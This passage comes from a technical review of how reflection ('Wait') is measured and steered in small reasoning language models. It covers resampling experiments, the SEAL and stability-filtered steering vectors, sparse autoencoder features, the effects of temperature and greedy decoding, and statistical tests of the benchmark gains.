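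Hiding a passage from the model takes less compute than resampling but has a similar weakness. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026), which replaces parts of a solution with placeholder tokens, acknowledges that the model never saw such gaps in pretraining and may react to the gap itself. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues against resampling because it takes a lot of compute and doesn't isolate the direct influence of one passage on another. Direct influence matters for mapping how the steps of an argument depend on each other, but a test of whether a reflection changed the final answer should measure the total effect, including the effect of everything the reflection led the model to write afterwards.

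### Forcing the model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tried making the model reconsider. After a first pass, they ran the model again with the added text "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." In mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their counts also give the share of wrong answers that the second pass fixed and the share of correct answers that it lost.

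| Model and task | First pass | Second pass | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

In mathematics, the smallest model was as likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one as to fix a wrong one. Its overall accuracy rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as correct ones. With the same two rates, a model that started above about 50% accuracy would have become less accurate.

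The experiment compares the first pass with a second pass that includes the cue, but it has no second pass without the cue. An independent second attempt at the same prompt would have the same expected accuracy as the first, so random variation between attempts can't explain a gain of 8.4 points. But the second pass may also have given the model more room to finish, or another chance to put its answer in the required format. A second pass with a neutral instruction such as "Continue" would separate these effects from the effect of being told to reconsider. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro tried three alternative cues, but none is neutral, because they all suggest that the first attempt was wrong.

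The paper also reports that reconsideration helps most when the model is uncertain, but it remains unclear whether entropy is a good guide to when to ask for it. In mathematics, reconsideration raised accuracy by 15.4 points for the fifth of traces with the highest entropy and by 5.8 points for the rest, but the high-entropy traces also had more wrong answers to fix. In a regression that accounted for the problem and for whether the first answer was correct, entropy made almost no difference to accuracy on the second pass. A smaller test on the final checkpoint did find a strong relationship.

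### Reconsidering or trying again

A second pass uses tokens that the model could have used for another attempt. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods with repeated sampling, in which the model solves a problem several times and its most common answer is taken as final. The study tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics sets. It counted every token that a method generated and compared the method with repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens.

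No method reliably beat repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times, scored lower than repeated sampling in all six combinations of model and question set. In five of the six, it had exactly the same accuracy as a single greedy answer, despite using about five to six times as many tokens. On MATH-500, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with both Self-Refine and a single greedy answer, but 73.0% with repeated sampling that used as many tokens as Self-Refine.

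Another method, Reflexion, uses the model's assessment of its own answer to decide whether to try again. The smallest model rated all its answers correct, so it never retried. Mirzaei therefore added a version that always reflects, which also scored below repeated sampling in all six settings.

These results don't rule out the gain d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found. Voting needs at least three attempts to help, because two attempts that disagree produce a tie. In Mirzaei's data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed about five attempts per question to gain eight points on MATH-500. If the gain from one cued second pass is real, that pass may be more efficient than voting, but nobody has compared the two on the same model with equal compute.

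Mirzaei ran each method once on small models that had not been trained to produce long reasoning traces, and prompted them to review a complete answer. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about a reflection that a reasoning model starts by itself partway through a solution.

### Cost and limits

Resampling a whole trace takes a lot of compute. Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of that length needs about 14,400 continuations. If each continuation averages half the length of the trace, that is about 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times as many as in the original trace. Testing one reflection takes only 200 continuations, but with 100 on each side of the comparison, the test can reliably detect only changes of about 20 percentage points or more.

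Scanning every sentence also produces false alarms. With 100 continuations at each of 144 places and a success rate near 50%, the largest jump in success rate between neighbouring sentences would be nearly 20 percentage points even if no sentence had any effect. A sentence that stands out needs to be retested with fresh continuations, as do boundaries selected for a high stability score.

Testing many reflections a few times each is a more efficient way to estimate the average effect of reflection. Macar and colleagues used a similar design to study how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from every sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. "Hmm" was among the sentences that most lowered the chance of an interview for two of the eight résumés, but only by 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points. Traces containing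 "Therefore, the answer is no" nearly always ended in a rejection, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes training probes to predict a sentence's importance from the model's activations, which would avoid most of the resampling. This could make screening long traces practical. But a probe trained on resampled estimates can learn their systematic errors, so confirming an important case would still require resampling.

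Such errors can come from the rule for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues set the threshold at the median similarity in their data, which was 0.8. In the earlier example, 40 continuations opened with a similar reflection. If the rule misclassified 20 of them as different, the measured importance would fall from 0.19 to 0.11. Similarity in meaning is also a poor test for reflection. "Wait, the multiples of 15 are in both groups" and "The multiples of 15 are in both groups" mean nearly the same thing, but only the first has a reflection marker. It is better to sort the continuations with the same detector that counts reflections.

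A reflection can also be sufficient to produce the right answer without being necessary. If the model would have caught the same mistake another way, removing the reflection doesn't change the outcome, so its measured importance is close to zero. An influence can also be spread over too many sentences for a test of single sentences to detect. When Macar and colleagues transferred growing portions of the hinted traces to a prompt without the hint, the model's preference for the hinted answer usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence.

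Finally, a reflection's importance depends on the temperature and top-p, which determine what alternatives replace it and how often the model recovers without it. At T = 0, resampling produces almost no alternatives to compare. A reflection that matters at T = 0.6 may matter less at T = 1 because the model has more ways to reach the same correction. It may also matter more if the extra randomness causes mistakes that only a check would catch.

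## Building a steering vector from behaviour that occurs only sometimes

Resampling shows how often a model reflects at a given point in a trace and whether the reflection matters. To change how often it reflects, researchers use a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations while the model writes. They usually build the vector from the places where the model reflected in one set of traces. Most of those reflections don't recur when the model continues again from the same text. Zhuang and colleagues argue that these unstable places dilute the vector and that it is better to keep only the places where reflection recurs consistently. Their filtered vector worked better, but their theory doesn't explain why.

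### Difference of means and SEAL

A layer's activation at one token is a point in a space with many dimensions, 4,096 of them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The difference-of-means method averages the points where a behaviour occurs and subtracts the average of the points where it doesn't:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

During generation, the software adds αv to the activation h at one layer, where v is the steering vector. The size of the coefficient α sets the strength of the change, and its sign sets the direction. Later layers use the changed activation, so the token probabilities change. The software still draws tokens at random, so steering raises or lowers a trigger probability.

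SEAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, applies this to reflection:

1. The model solves 1,000 training problems from MATH.
2. A program splits each trace at double line breaks and uses keywords to label paragraphs as reflections or changes of approach. It counts all other paragraphs as ordinary steps.
3. The researchers average the activations at the line breaks for each group, and subtract the reflection average from the ordinary one.
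4. When the model solves new problems, the software adds the result at every double line break, with α = 1.

SEAL steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at layer 20 of 28. Under greedy decoding, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 67.0% to 78.0%, and the average response shrank from 4,526 tokens to 3,154. The effect depends on the direction of steering. In the 7-billion-parameter version, SEAL raised accuracy from 85.8% to 89.4%, while a vector that weakened ordinary steps lowered it to 65.0%.

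Chen and colleagues also tried lowering the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The model then wrote more reflections that used different words. Steering reduced those reflections too, which is good evidence that the vector affects more than a few marker words.

Zhuang and colleagues used a slightly different method. They computed a difference within each of 100 problems and averaged the results. They also subtracted in the opposite order and used α = −100, so the push is still away from reflection. Finally, they normalised the vector to length 1, which means a weak signal no longer produces a weak push, though it can still produce a push in the wrong direction.

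### Other ways to find a direction

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used GPT-4o instead of keywords to label behaviours in traces from 500 tasks. They averaged the activations over each labelled passage and the token just before it, then subtracted the average over all the text. Including the behaviour in the second average makes little difference. If the behaviour takes up a share f of the tokens and both averages weight tokens equally, then

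mean(behaviour) − mean(all) = (1 − f) × [mean(behaviour) − mean(rest)]

The vector is shorter but points the same way, and its length doesn't matter because Venhoff and colleagues rescaled it. They chose the layer where they estimated that the vector most changed the next-token probabilities, which was layer 17 for backtracking in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 50 new tasks, backtracking increased when they added the backtracking vector and decreased when they subtracted it.

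A vector built from activations 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking, the early position that Ward and colleagues identified, steered the model more effectively than one built from activations at the start of backtracking.

Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained one with 65,536 features on a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama. They ranked the features by how strongly they responded around ten words typical of reasoning, took the top 200, and kept 46 after inspecting them by hand. Strengthening the best of ten features tested raised accuracy on the 30 AIME 2024 problems from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of only four problems.

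*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such features with vectors built by Venhoff and colleagues' method. The table shows how often language-model judges rated a steered continuation as having more backtracking than an unsteered one.

| Model and problems | Difference of means | Autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | 67% | 69% |
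| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA | 61% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 55% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 80% | 81% |

With 200 responses per comparison, the two large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But Fang and colleagues tested dozens of candidate features on 50 other responses and kept the most effective one, so some of the advantage may come from that selection rather than from the autoencoder.

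A feature that steers reflection may only detect particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, inserted a few words into text without reasoning and found that 45% to 90% of candidate features responded. Of the 248 other features they examined, none passed a further test with paraphrases and counterexamples. This test was strict because a language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples to each feature. It also doesn't rule out a signal spread over many features. SEAL could have the same problem with keywords, since it uses them to choose its examples.

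Researchers can also learn a vector by gradient descent, or drop inconsistent examples before averaging, as stability filtering does. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, a 2026 paper on simple steering, notes that learned vectors can give strong control but are harder to train and interpret.

### The dilution model

Zhuang and colleagues describe the activation at a keyword boundary b as

h_b = z_b δ + μ(c_b) + ε_b

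Here δ is the direction shared by all real reflections, μ(c_b) is the part that depends on the context c_b, and ε_b is random noise. The variable z_b is 1 if the model is committed to reflecting, which happens with probability p_b (the trigger probability), and 0 otherwise. Ordinary steps have the same form without the δ term.

Suppose the context terms have the same average in both groups and the noise averages to zero. Subtracting the means then leaves, on average,

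E[v] ≈ p̄ δ

where p̄ is the average trigger probability. Since p̄ was 0.167 at the 541 boundaries, the mean difference would contain only about a sixth of δ. Normalising restores the length, but it enlarges any remaining noise along with the signal.

Stability filtering keeps only the 36 boundaries that scored 0.8 or more. Their scores average about 0.9, so the expected signal rises by a factor of 5.4, from 0.167δ to 0.9δ.

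Zhuang and colleagues also try to remove traces of the question itself, such as whether it concerns algebra or geometry. They feed the model each question without a solution, average its activations, and find the four directions in which the questions differ most. If the columns of a matrix V hold these directions, the corrected vector is

v − V(Vᵀv)

This removes the part of v that lies along any of the four directions. It would also remove part of δ if reflection shared any of those directions.

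To check the choice of four directions, the researchers trained classifiers to identify which of seven subjects a question was about. Classifiers using only the four directions were right 39% of the time, and those using everything else were right 25% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. With 16 directions, accuracy from everything else fell to 5%. A result that far below guessing suggests a flaw in the test, so it is weak evidence that the projection separates content cleanly.

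### What filtering and projection achieved

The ablations used MATH-500 with greedy decoding and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Vector | Accuracy | Change from SEAL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.182 | −24.4 |
| SEAL, all 541 boundaries | 0.426 | – |
| 36 random boundaries, average of five sets | 0.425 ± 0.023 | −0.1 |
| Projection alone | 0.442 | +1.6 |
| Soft weighting by stability score | 0.448 | +2.2 |
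| Stability filtering alone | 0.496 | +7.0 |
| Filtering and projection | 0.504 | +7.8 |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement. Projection alone gained eight questions out of 500, and adding it to filtering gained four, so either gain could be due to chance. With α = −50 instead of −100, projection alone scored slightly below SEAL.

The random subsets are a useful control because they show that using fewer boundaries doesn't help by itself. Zhuang and colleagues report that the filtered vector is 3.1 standard deviations above the subsets' average, but a standard deviation estimated from five values is imprecise. Allowing for that imprecision, a sixth random subset would land at least this far from the average about one time in 20. They also chose the threshold of 0.8 from a sweep on the same test questions, which favours the filtered vector. The gain is probably real, but its size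 is uncertain.

Without steering, the same model scores 0.608 when it can write 4,096 tokens, so many of its failures at the 1,024-token limit are probably unfinished answers. A vector can therefore raise the score just by making the model finish sooner.

### Noise doesn't explain the gain

Cutting 541 boundaries to 36 reduces dilution and makes the signal 5.4 times as strong, but averaging fewer boundaries also leaves more noise. If each boundary has independent noise of the same size, the noise in the average grows by a factor of √(541/36), or 3.9. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of only about 1.4.

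The model also predicts that soft weighting should beat the cutoff. If boundary b has weight w_b, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

Σ w_b p_b / √(Σ w_b²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when each weight is proportional to p_b. A boundary with a trigger probability of 0.5 still contains some signal, which a cutoff at 0.8 discards. The table applies the formula to the reported scores, assuming that they are the true probabilities and that every boundary between 0.1 and 0.7 has that group's average of 0.27. Noise is given as a multiple of the noise at one boundary.

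| Boundaries used | Signal | Noise | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 at random | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 0.425 |
| All 541, equal weights | 0.17 | 0.04 | 3.9 | 0.426 |
| 36 with scores of 0.8 or more | 0.90 | 0.17 | 5.4 | 0.496 |
| All 541, weighted by score | 0.50 | 0.07 | 6.7 | 0.448 |

Soft weighting has the best predicted ratio but gained less than a third as much as filtering. Errors in the scores are unlikely to explain this, because in the earlier mixture of boundaries with probabilities of 0.03, 0.41 and 0.90, weighting by a score from ten draws still gives a ratio of 6.7, compared with 5.3 for the cutoff. But filtering beat soft weighting by only 24 questions, so chance may explain part of the gap.

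The random subsets are a bigger problem for the theory. Their ratio should be about a quarter of the full set's. If δ is as long as the typical noise at one boundary, the full set's vector should have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with δ, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random subset's vector should have a similarity of only 0.71, yet the two performed equally well.

The gain from filtering must come from something the model leaves out. If averaging noise was already too small to matter, which is the simplest explanation for the random subsets' results, the full SEAL vector would already point almost exactly along δ, and filtering could not improve it. If noise did matter, the random subsets should have done worse.

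### Is the outcome still open when the activation is read?

In the model, z is like a coin toss at each boundary. But Zhuang and colleagues took the activations from the original traces, where a keyword had already appeared at all 541 boundaries. They read each activation at the paragraph's first token, which could be the line break, as in Chen and colleagues' method, or the word after it.

If the token is the word "Wait", the random outcome is already decided, so z is 1 even for a reflection that had a 3% chance of occurring. The signal would then depend on the share of keyword matches that are real reflections, which the stability scores don't measure. If 70% were real, the mean difference would contain about 0.7δ, even with an average trigger probability of 0.167.

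If the token is the line break, the model hasn't yet sampled the next word. All ten continuations share this activation, so it can't contain a different z for each. It could contain a graded signal that is stronger where reflection is more likely. If that signal were proportional to p, the mean difference would again be p̄δ, even without a coin toss. Ward and colleagues' results fit a graded signal better than a commitment, since their direction appears before backtracking but also in many places where no backtracking follows.

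The same applies to a phrase such as "make sure" in the middle of a paragraph, because the first token comes before it in either case.

Results from Zhuang and colleagues' probe of these activations are inconclusive. The probe's confidence was higher at stable boundaries, as the dilution model predicts, but still fairly high at the least stable ones, which should contain almost none of δ.

### What could explain the result

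One candidate is a systematic difference in context. The dilution model assumes that the context terms cancel, but Zhuang and colleagues note that keyword boundaries tend to occur at harder or more uncertain points than ordinary steps. If boundaries with low scores share a feature like this, averaging more of them won't remove it.

Suppose every boundary that scores below 0.8 has an extra component half as long as δ and at right angles to it. Without noise, the full set's vector would point about 70 degrees away from δ, the score-weighted vector 33 degrees away, and the filtered vector in exactly the same direction as δ. Random subsets would have the same bias as the full set. Ranking the vectors by these angles gives the order of accuracy that the researchers observed, with the random subsets level with SEAL.

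Experiments on corrupted training data make this more plausible. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 40% of the examples used to build a steering vector. Random text shortened the vector but barely changed its direction, and swapped labels had a similar effect. Examples of a different behaviour changed its direction. By analogy, unrelated keyword matches should mostly shorten SEAL's vector, which normalising corrects, while matches with something in common could change its direction. The analogy is limited because the experiments tested traits such as power-seeking in models without long reasoning traces, and corrupted at most 40% of the examples, whereas over 90% of Zhuang and colleagues' boundaries scored below the threshold.

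Any harmful bias is more likely to come from the 213 boundaries that scored between 0.1 and 0.7 than from coincidental keywords. When weights are proportional to the score, those 213 boundaries get about 64% of the weight. The 292 boundaries that scored 0 get none, yet this weighting gained only 2.2 points. Proportional weights therefore exclude the boundaries that scored 0, although Zhuang and colleagues say that only a hard cutoff can fully exclude boundaries with very low scores.

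Chen and colleagues' test of keyword rules supports the same conclusion. Using only the opening words gave the same score as the full rules on MATH-500 (78.0%) and a lower score on programming problems (25.3% compared with 28.5%), even though phrases inside a paragraph seem more likely to match by coincidence than an opening "Wait".

The strength of the push could also account for some of the gain.

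| Coefficient α | SEAL | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.258 | 0.254 |
| −50 | 0.348 | 0.364 |
| −100 | 0.426 | 0.496 |

The two vectors perform almost equally at α = −20 and clearly differ only at −100, where the sweep ends with both still improving. At the same α, a vector better aligned with δ pushes harder along it. If we interpolate between the last two rows, the filtered vector would match SEAL's 0.426 at about −73. Steering more strongly with the SEAL vector might therefore close some of the gap, but Zhuang and colleagues didn't test this.

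Comparing the vectors directly would help to distinguish these explanations without generating new text. If vectors from different random subsets of 36 have a cosine similarity near 1, averaging noise is negligible. If the filtered vector differs from the full one by much more than the random ones do, filtering has changed the direction systematically. The differences from individual problems are also worth comparing, because *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2026 thesis, found that steering is most reliable when these differences point in similar directions and the two groups of activations are well separated.

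A vector built only from the 213 middle boundaries would test the bias directly. If it steers worse than vectors built from random subsets of the same size, even at the best coefficient found, then including those boundaries harms steering.

### A procedure and its cost

Stability filtering is still worth trying, as long as the comparison includes simpler vectors. A practical version has these steps:

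1. Generate traces for at least 100 problems that won't appear in the final test. Use the temperature, top-p and prompt template that the steered model will use.
2. Mark the boundaries with a fixed detector, and have people check a sample of the marked paragraphs.
3. Draw ten continuations at each boundary under the same conditions. Count the behaviour only if it occurs in the first new paragraph.
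4. Take fresh draws at the boundaries near or above the threshold, and use only these for the final score.
5. Save the activations at both the line break and the first word, and build a vector from each.
6. Subtract the average of ordinary steps from the same problems and similar positions in the trace, so that less of the context remains.
7. Build comparison vectors from all boundaries, from score-weighted boundaries and from random subsets of the same size.
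8. Choose the layer, threshold and coefficient on separate problems, and extend the range of coefficients until accuracy stops improving.

When a marker opens a paragraph, reading the model's next-token probabilities can replace most of the sampling in step 3. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, 2025) cut traces just before "wait" and added up the probabilities of all its spellings. But a high probability of "wait" doesn't guarantee that the model will check its work usefully. When they strengthened some of the features that promote the word, the model soon wrote nothing but "wait".

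Step 3 generates up to 692,480 tokens (541 boundaries, with ten continuations each of at most 128 tokens), or about 19,000 for each of the 36 boundaries that pass. The original 100 traces add about 450,000 tokens if their average length matches the model's average on MATH-500. Step 4 adds up to 307,200 if 60 boundaries need 40 fresh draws each. The total is about 1.4 million tokens.

Testing the vectors can take about ten times as many tokens as building them. One run through MATH-500 at the 1,024-token limit generates up to 512,000 tokens. Testing the full vector, the filtered vector and five random vectors at four coefficients each would take 28 runs, or up to 14 million tokens.

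## Testing a steering vector under several sampling conditions

A steering vector changes the scores that the model computes for each token, and the sampling conditions determine how much of that change appears in the text. Researchers often test reflection vectors at a single setting, often greedy decoding. This can hide a strong effect or exaggerate a small difference between two vectors.

### How temperature changes the measured effect

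Suppose steering adds δ to the score gap between "Wait" and "So", the only two possible tokens at a boundary. By the softmax formula,

log odds of "Wait" = (z_w − z_s + δ) / T

so steering moves the log odds by δ/T. If the trigger probability is 0.20 at T = 1, the gap before steering is log(0.25), or −1.39. The table gives the trigger probability with no steering, with a push towards reflection and with a push away from it.

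| Temperature | No steering | δ = +1.5 | δ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.0004 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At T = 1, the push of +1.5 raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.53. Under greedy decoding, the same push takes the model from never reflecting at this boundary to always reflecting, because the gap rises just above zero. The push of −1 cuts the probability by more than half at T = 1 but doesn't change the greedy output, because "So" was already the more likely token.

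Top-p sampling also distorts the result. At T = 0.6, the push of −1 lowers the probability of "Wait" from 0.09 to 0.02. With a top-p of 0.95, the software keeps the word at 0.09 but drops it at 0.02, so the push appears to suppress it completely.

Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the difference between two vectors. If a reflection has a probability of 0.9 at T = 0.7, its score gap is 1.54. With a vector that lowers the gap by 1.4, greedy decoding still produces the reflection every time, while with one that lowers it by 1.7, it never does. Under sampling at T = 0.7, the reflection has a probability of 0.55 with the first vector and 0.44 with the second.

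Real steering vectors don't add the same δ everywhere. Du and colleagues found that stronger steering shifted more probability towards or away from reflection tokens, as the formula predicts, but the size of the shift also depends on the context. The best evidence comes from *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which uses one network to describe an activation in words and another to turn the words back into an activation. Vitenko edited the descriptions at 200 boundaries before an ordinary paragraph and 200 before a "Wait", added the resulting change in activation once, and sampled short continuations. The table shows the share of continuations in which the first sentence of the next paragraph had a marker of doubt.

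| Added at the boundary | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The edit towards continuing moved the log odds by about −2.3 before "Wait" but only −0.3 before ordinary paragraphs, where the random vector had just as large an effect. These are averages, and each boundary had its own edit, so they give only a rough idea of how δ varies. In a two-way choice, greedy decoding would not show the fall in the probability of "Wait" from 96.5% to 74.2% or the rise from 8.8% to 35.1%, because "Wait" remains the more likely token in the first case and the less likely one in the second.

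The 96.5% is also hard to reconcile with Zhuang and colleagues' mean stability score of 0.167. Vitenko's test used a different model (Qwen3-1.7B) and mostly easy questions, and every boundary came before an opening "Wait", whereas Zhuang and colleagues included phrases in the middle of a paragraph. Vitenko's rule also accepts any of 13 markers. Whichever difference matters most, a low chance of recurrence is not a general property of reflections in small reasoning models.

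### The main benchmark results

Zhuang and colleagues built their final vector from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, combining stability filtering with the projection that removes question content. They tested it on MATH-500 with greedy decoding and a limit of 4,096 tokens, and reused it unchanged on two related models of the same size.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Average words | Reflection keywords per response |
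|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No steering | 0.608 | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| | Prompt: "use less reflection" | 0.672 | 1,116 | 24.3 |
| | Vector built from that prompt | 0.610 | 1,604 | 39.4 |
| | SEAL | 0.734 | 1,103 | 10.3 |
| | Filtered and projected | 0.784 | 1,008 | 10.7 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | No steering | 0.662 | 1,660 | 76.9 |
| | SEAL | 0.766 | 1,230 | 43.7 |
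| | Filtered and projected | 0.816 | 1,147 | 39.8 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | No steering | 0.726 | 1,323 | 35.1 |
| | SEAL | 0.752 | 1,076 | 17.9 |
| | Filtered and projected | 0.812 | 1,016 | 14.5 |

The new vector beat SEAL by 5 or 6 points on all three models, so a lucky run on one model is unlikely to explain the gain. However, the three tests share the same vectors and the same 500 questions. On the source model, the new vector left slightly more reflection keywords than SEAL did, so its five-point advantage there doesn't come from suppressing more of them.

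Besides reducing the keywords, the prompt raised accuracy by 6.4 points, about half of SEAL's gain of 12.6. The vector built from the prompt did almost nothing, so the failure was in turning the prompt into a steering direction. Vitenko also found prompting effective in another model, where a request to solve concisely and avoid repetition removed 52% of doubt paragraphs on easy arithmetic questions and shortened the responses by 37%, compared with 43% for Vitenko's vector. Any steering vector should therefore have to outperform a short prompt.

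### Better reasoning or just finishing in time

The source model's unsteered score more than triples when the token limit rises from 1,024 to 4,096, and 4,096 may still be too low. *From Emergence to Control* gives results for the same model on MATH-500 with a limit of 32,784 tokens, averaged over five seeds. The paper also includes a vector that can suppress or strengthen reflection.

| Setting | Accuracy | Average tokens |
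|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84.1% | 4,755 |
| Reflection suppressed | 83.2% | 3,716 |
| Reflection strengthened | 87.4% | 9,458 |

Given enough tokens, the unsteered model scores 84.1%, above the best steered score of 78.4% at 4,096 tokens. The effect of steering also reverses, since suppressing reflection lowered accuracy by about a point and strengthening it raised accuracy by three. The two studies used different vectors and probably different decoding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token limit. But it gives little reason to think this model reasons better on MATH-500 when it reflects less.

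The whole gain at 4,096 tokens could come from more responses finishing within the limit. Accuracy is the share of responses that finish, multiplied by the accuracy of those responses. If 70% of unsteered responses finished and 87% of those were correct, the score would be 0.609. If steering raised the share that finished to 90% and left their accuracy at 87%, the score would be 0.783. These are almost exactly the reported scores, even though the example assumes no improvement in the reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many responses reached the limit, so their results can't rule this out.

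Under greedy decoding, steering may also help the model escape loops, which were common in this model's greedy responses to AIME problems. MATH-500 is easier, but in the tests by Chen and colleagues the unsteered model scored only 67.0% on it with greedy decoding, and its responses were about as long on average as in the 84.1% result. A minority of greedy responses that never reached an answer may therefore explain much of the 17-point difference. A vector that interrupts loops would raise the score a lot under greedy decoding, but only a little at a temperature where the model rarely loops.

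Finishing sooner benefits a user with a strict token limit. For that user, a fair test would compare the steering vector with other ways to finish sooner, including a prompt.

### Settings chosen on the test questions

Zhuang and colleagues chose the stability threshold of 0.8 using the same 500 questions as in the main test. The longer limit makes the main test partly new, but any quirk of those questions that favoured 0.8 could also affect the main result. If five thresholds were equally good and chance moved each score independently by 1.5 points, the best-scoring threshold would look about 1.7 points better than it is. Zhuang and colleagues say they selected the coefficient of −100 on a held-out set, but the sweeps they report for it also use MATH-500.

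Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) took more care over the same problem in *Reflection Steering*. Their method shrinks the component of each activation that lies along a reflection direction. They had chosen the steering strength after seeing the results and had used some MATH-500 questions to build the direction. They therefore reported results on the 350 unused questions separately, then fixed the whole procedure and ran it on 500 new problems. The method saved 21.0% of tokens on the new problems, compared with 21.8% on MATH-500. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but the one-sided 95% bound was −1.69 points, so they could not show, as they had aimed to, that the loss was smaller than one point.

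Zhuang and colleagues also scored the boundaries at T = 0.7 but tested the vector at T = 0. The scores select places where reflection is likely under sampling, while a greedy test detects an effect only where steering changes the most likely token. A vector can therefore do well at one temperature and badly at the other. Testing at T = 0.7 would show whether the vector changes reflection at the temperature used to define it.

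### Is a five-point gap more than chance?

Both vectors ran on the same 500 questions, and many of those are so easy or so hard that both got the same result. Only the questions on which their results differ help show which vector is better. A standard error calculated for two separate sets of 500 questions does not account for this. It is 2.7 points for the difference between 0.734 and 0.784, which would make the 5-point gap about 1.9 standard errors.

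McNemar's test uses exactly these questions. If b is the number that only the new vector solved and c the number that only SEAL solved, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A gap of five percentage points on 500 questions means that b − c = 25. The result then depends on how many questions had different outcomes under the two vectors.

| Questions with different results | Solved only with the new vector | Solved only with SEAL | z |
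|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 35 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 85 | 55 | 30 | 2.7 |
| 165 | 95 | 70 | 1.9 |

The gap is significant at the usual 5% level (z above 1.96) if the vectors' results differed on fewer than about 160 questions. They probably did, but the totals alone don't show on how many questions the results differed. With several runs per question, the equivalent test averages the runs for each question in each condition, takes the difference between conditions, and bootstraps over questions.

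A claim that steering leaves accuracy unchanged needs a different test, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real loss. Hu and colleagues tested for equivalence, which required the whole 90% interval for the change in accuracy to lie within one percentage point of zero. The interval was −0.60 to +0.33 on MATH-500, which passed, and −4.38 to +1.18 on GPQA Diamond, which failed. Steering could therefore still reduce accuracy on GPQA Diamond by several points.

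### What tests with sampling have found

Most of the early vectors for reflection have had limited testing under sampling. Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results, as did Venhoff and colleagues, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), which steers models on questions about culture, gives the usual reason for greedy decoding, which is that sampling adds variance that can hide the effect of the intervention. That is sensible for its answers of at most 32 tokens. In a trace of thousands of tokens, flipping one near-tie between candidate tokens can send a greedy run down a different path, so greedy decoding doesn't make the cause of a change much clearer. Researchers can reduce sampling noise by adding runs, but they can't learn what a vector does at T = 0.6 from greedy runs. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a set of tests for steering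 methods, samples at T = 1.0 and uses greedy decoding only to compare vectors built from different training examples.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of greedy decoding and sampling, though for a different behaviour, step-by-step reasoning. Belitsky and colleagues steered six small models towards this behaviour by changing the stored representation of the prompt once, before generation. They tested each model on four sets of questions, with greedy decoding and with five sampled responses per question. Steering raised accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set under greedy decoding but in only 14 under sampling, and the average gain fell from 1.3 points to 0.6. Six combinations went from a gain under greedy decoding to a loss under sampling, and none went the other way. Most of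 those losses were under a point and could be noise, but the overall pattern suggests that greedy decoding overstated the benefit of steering.

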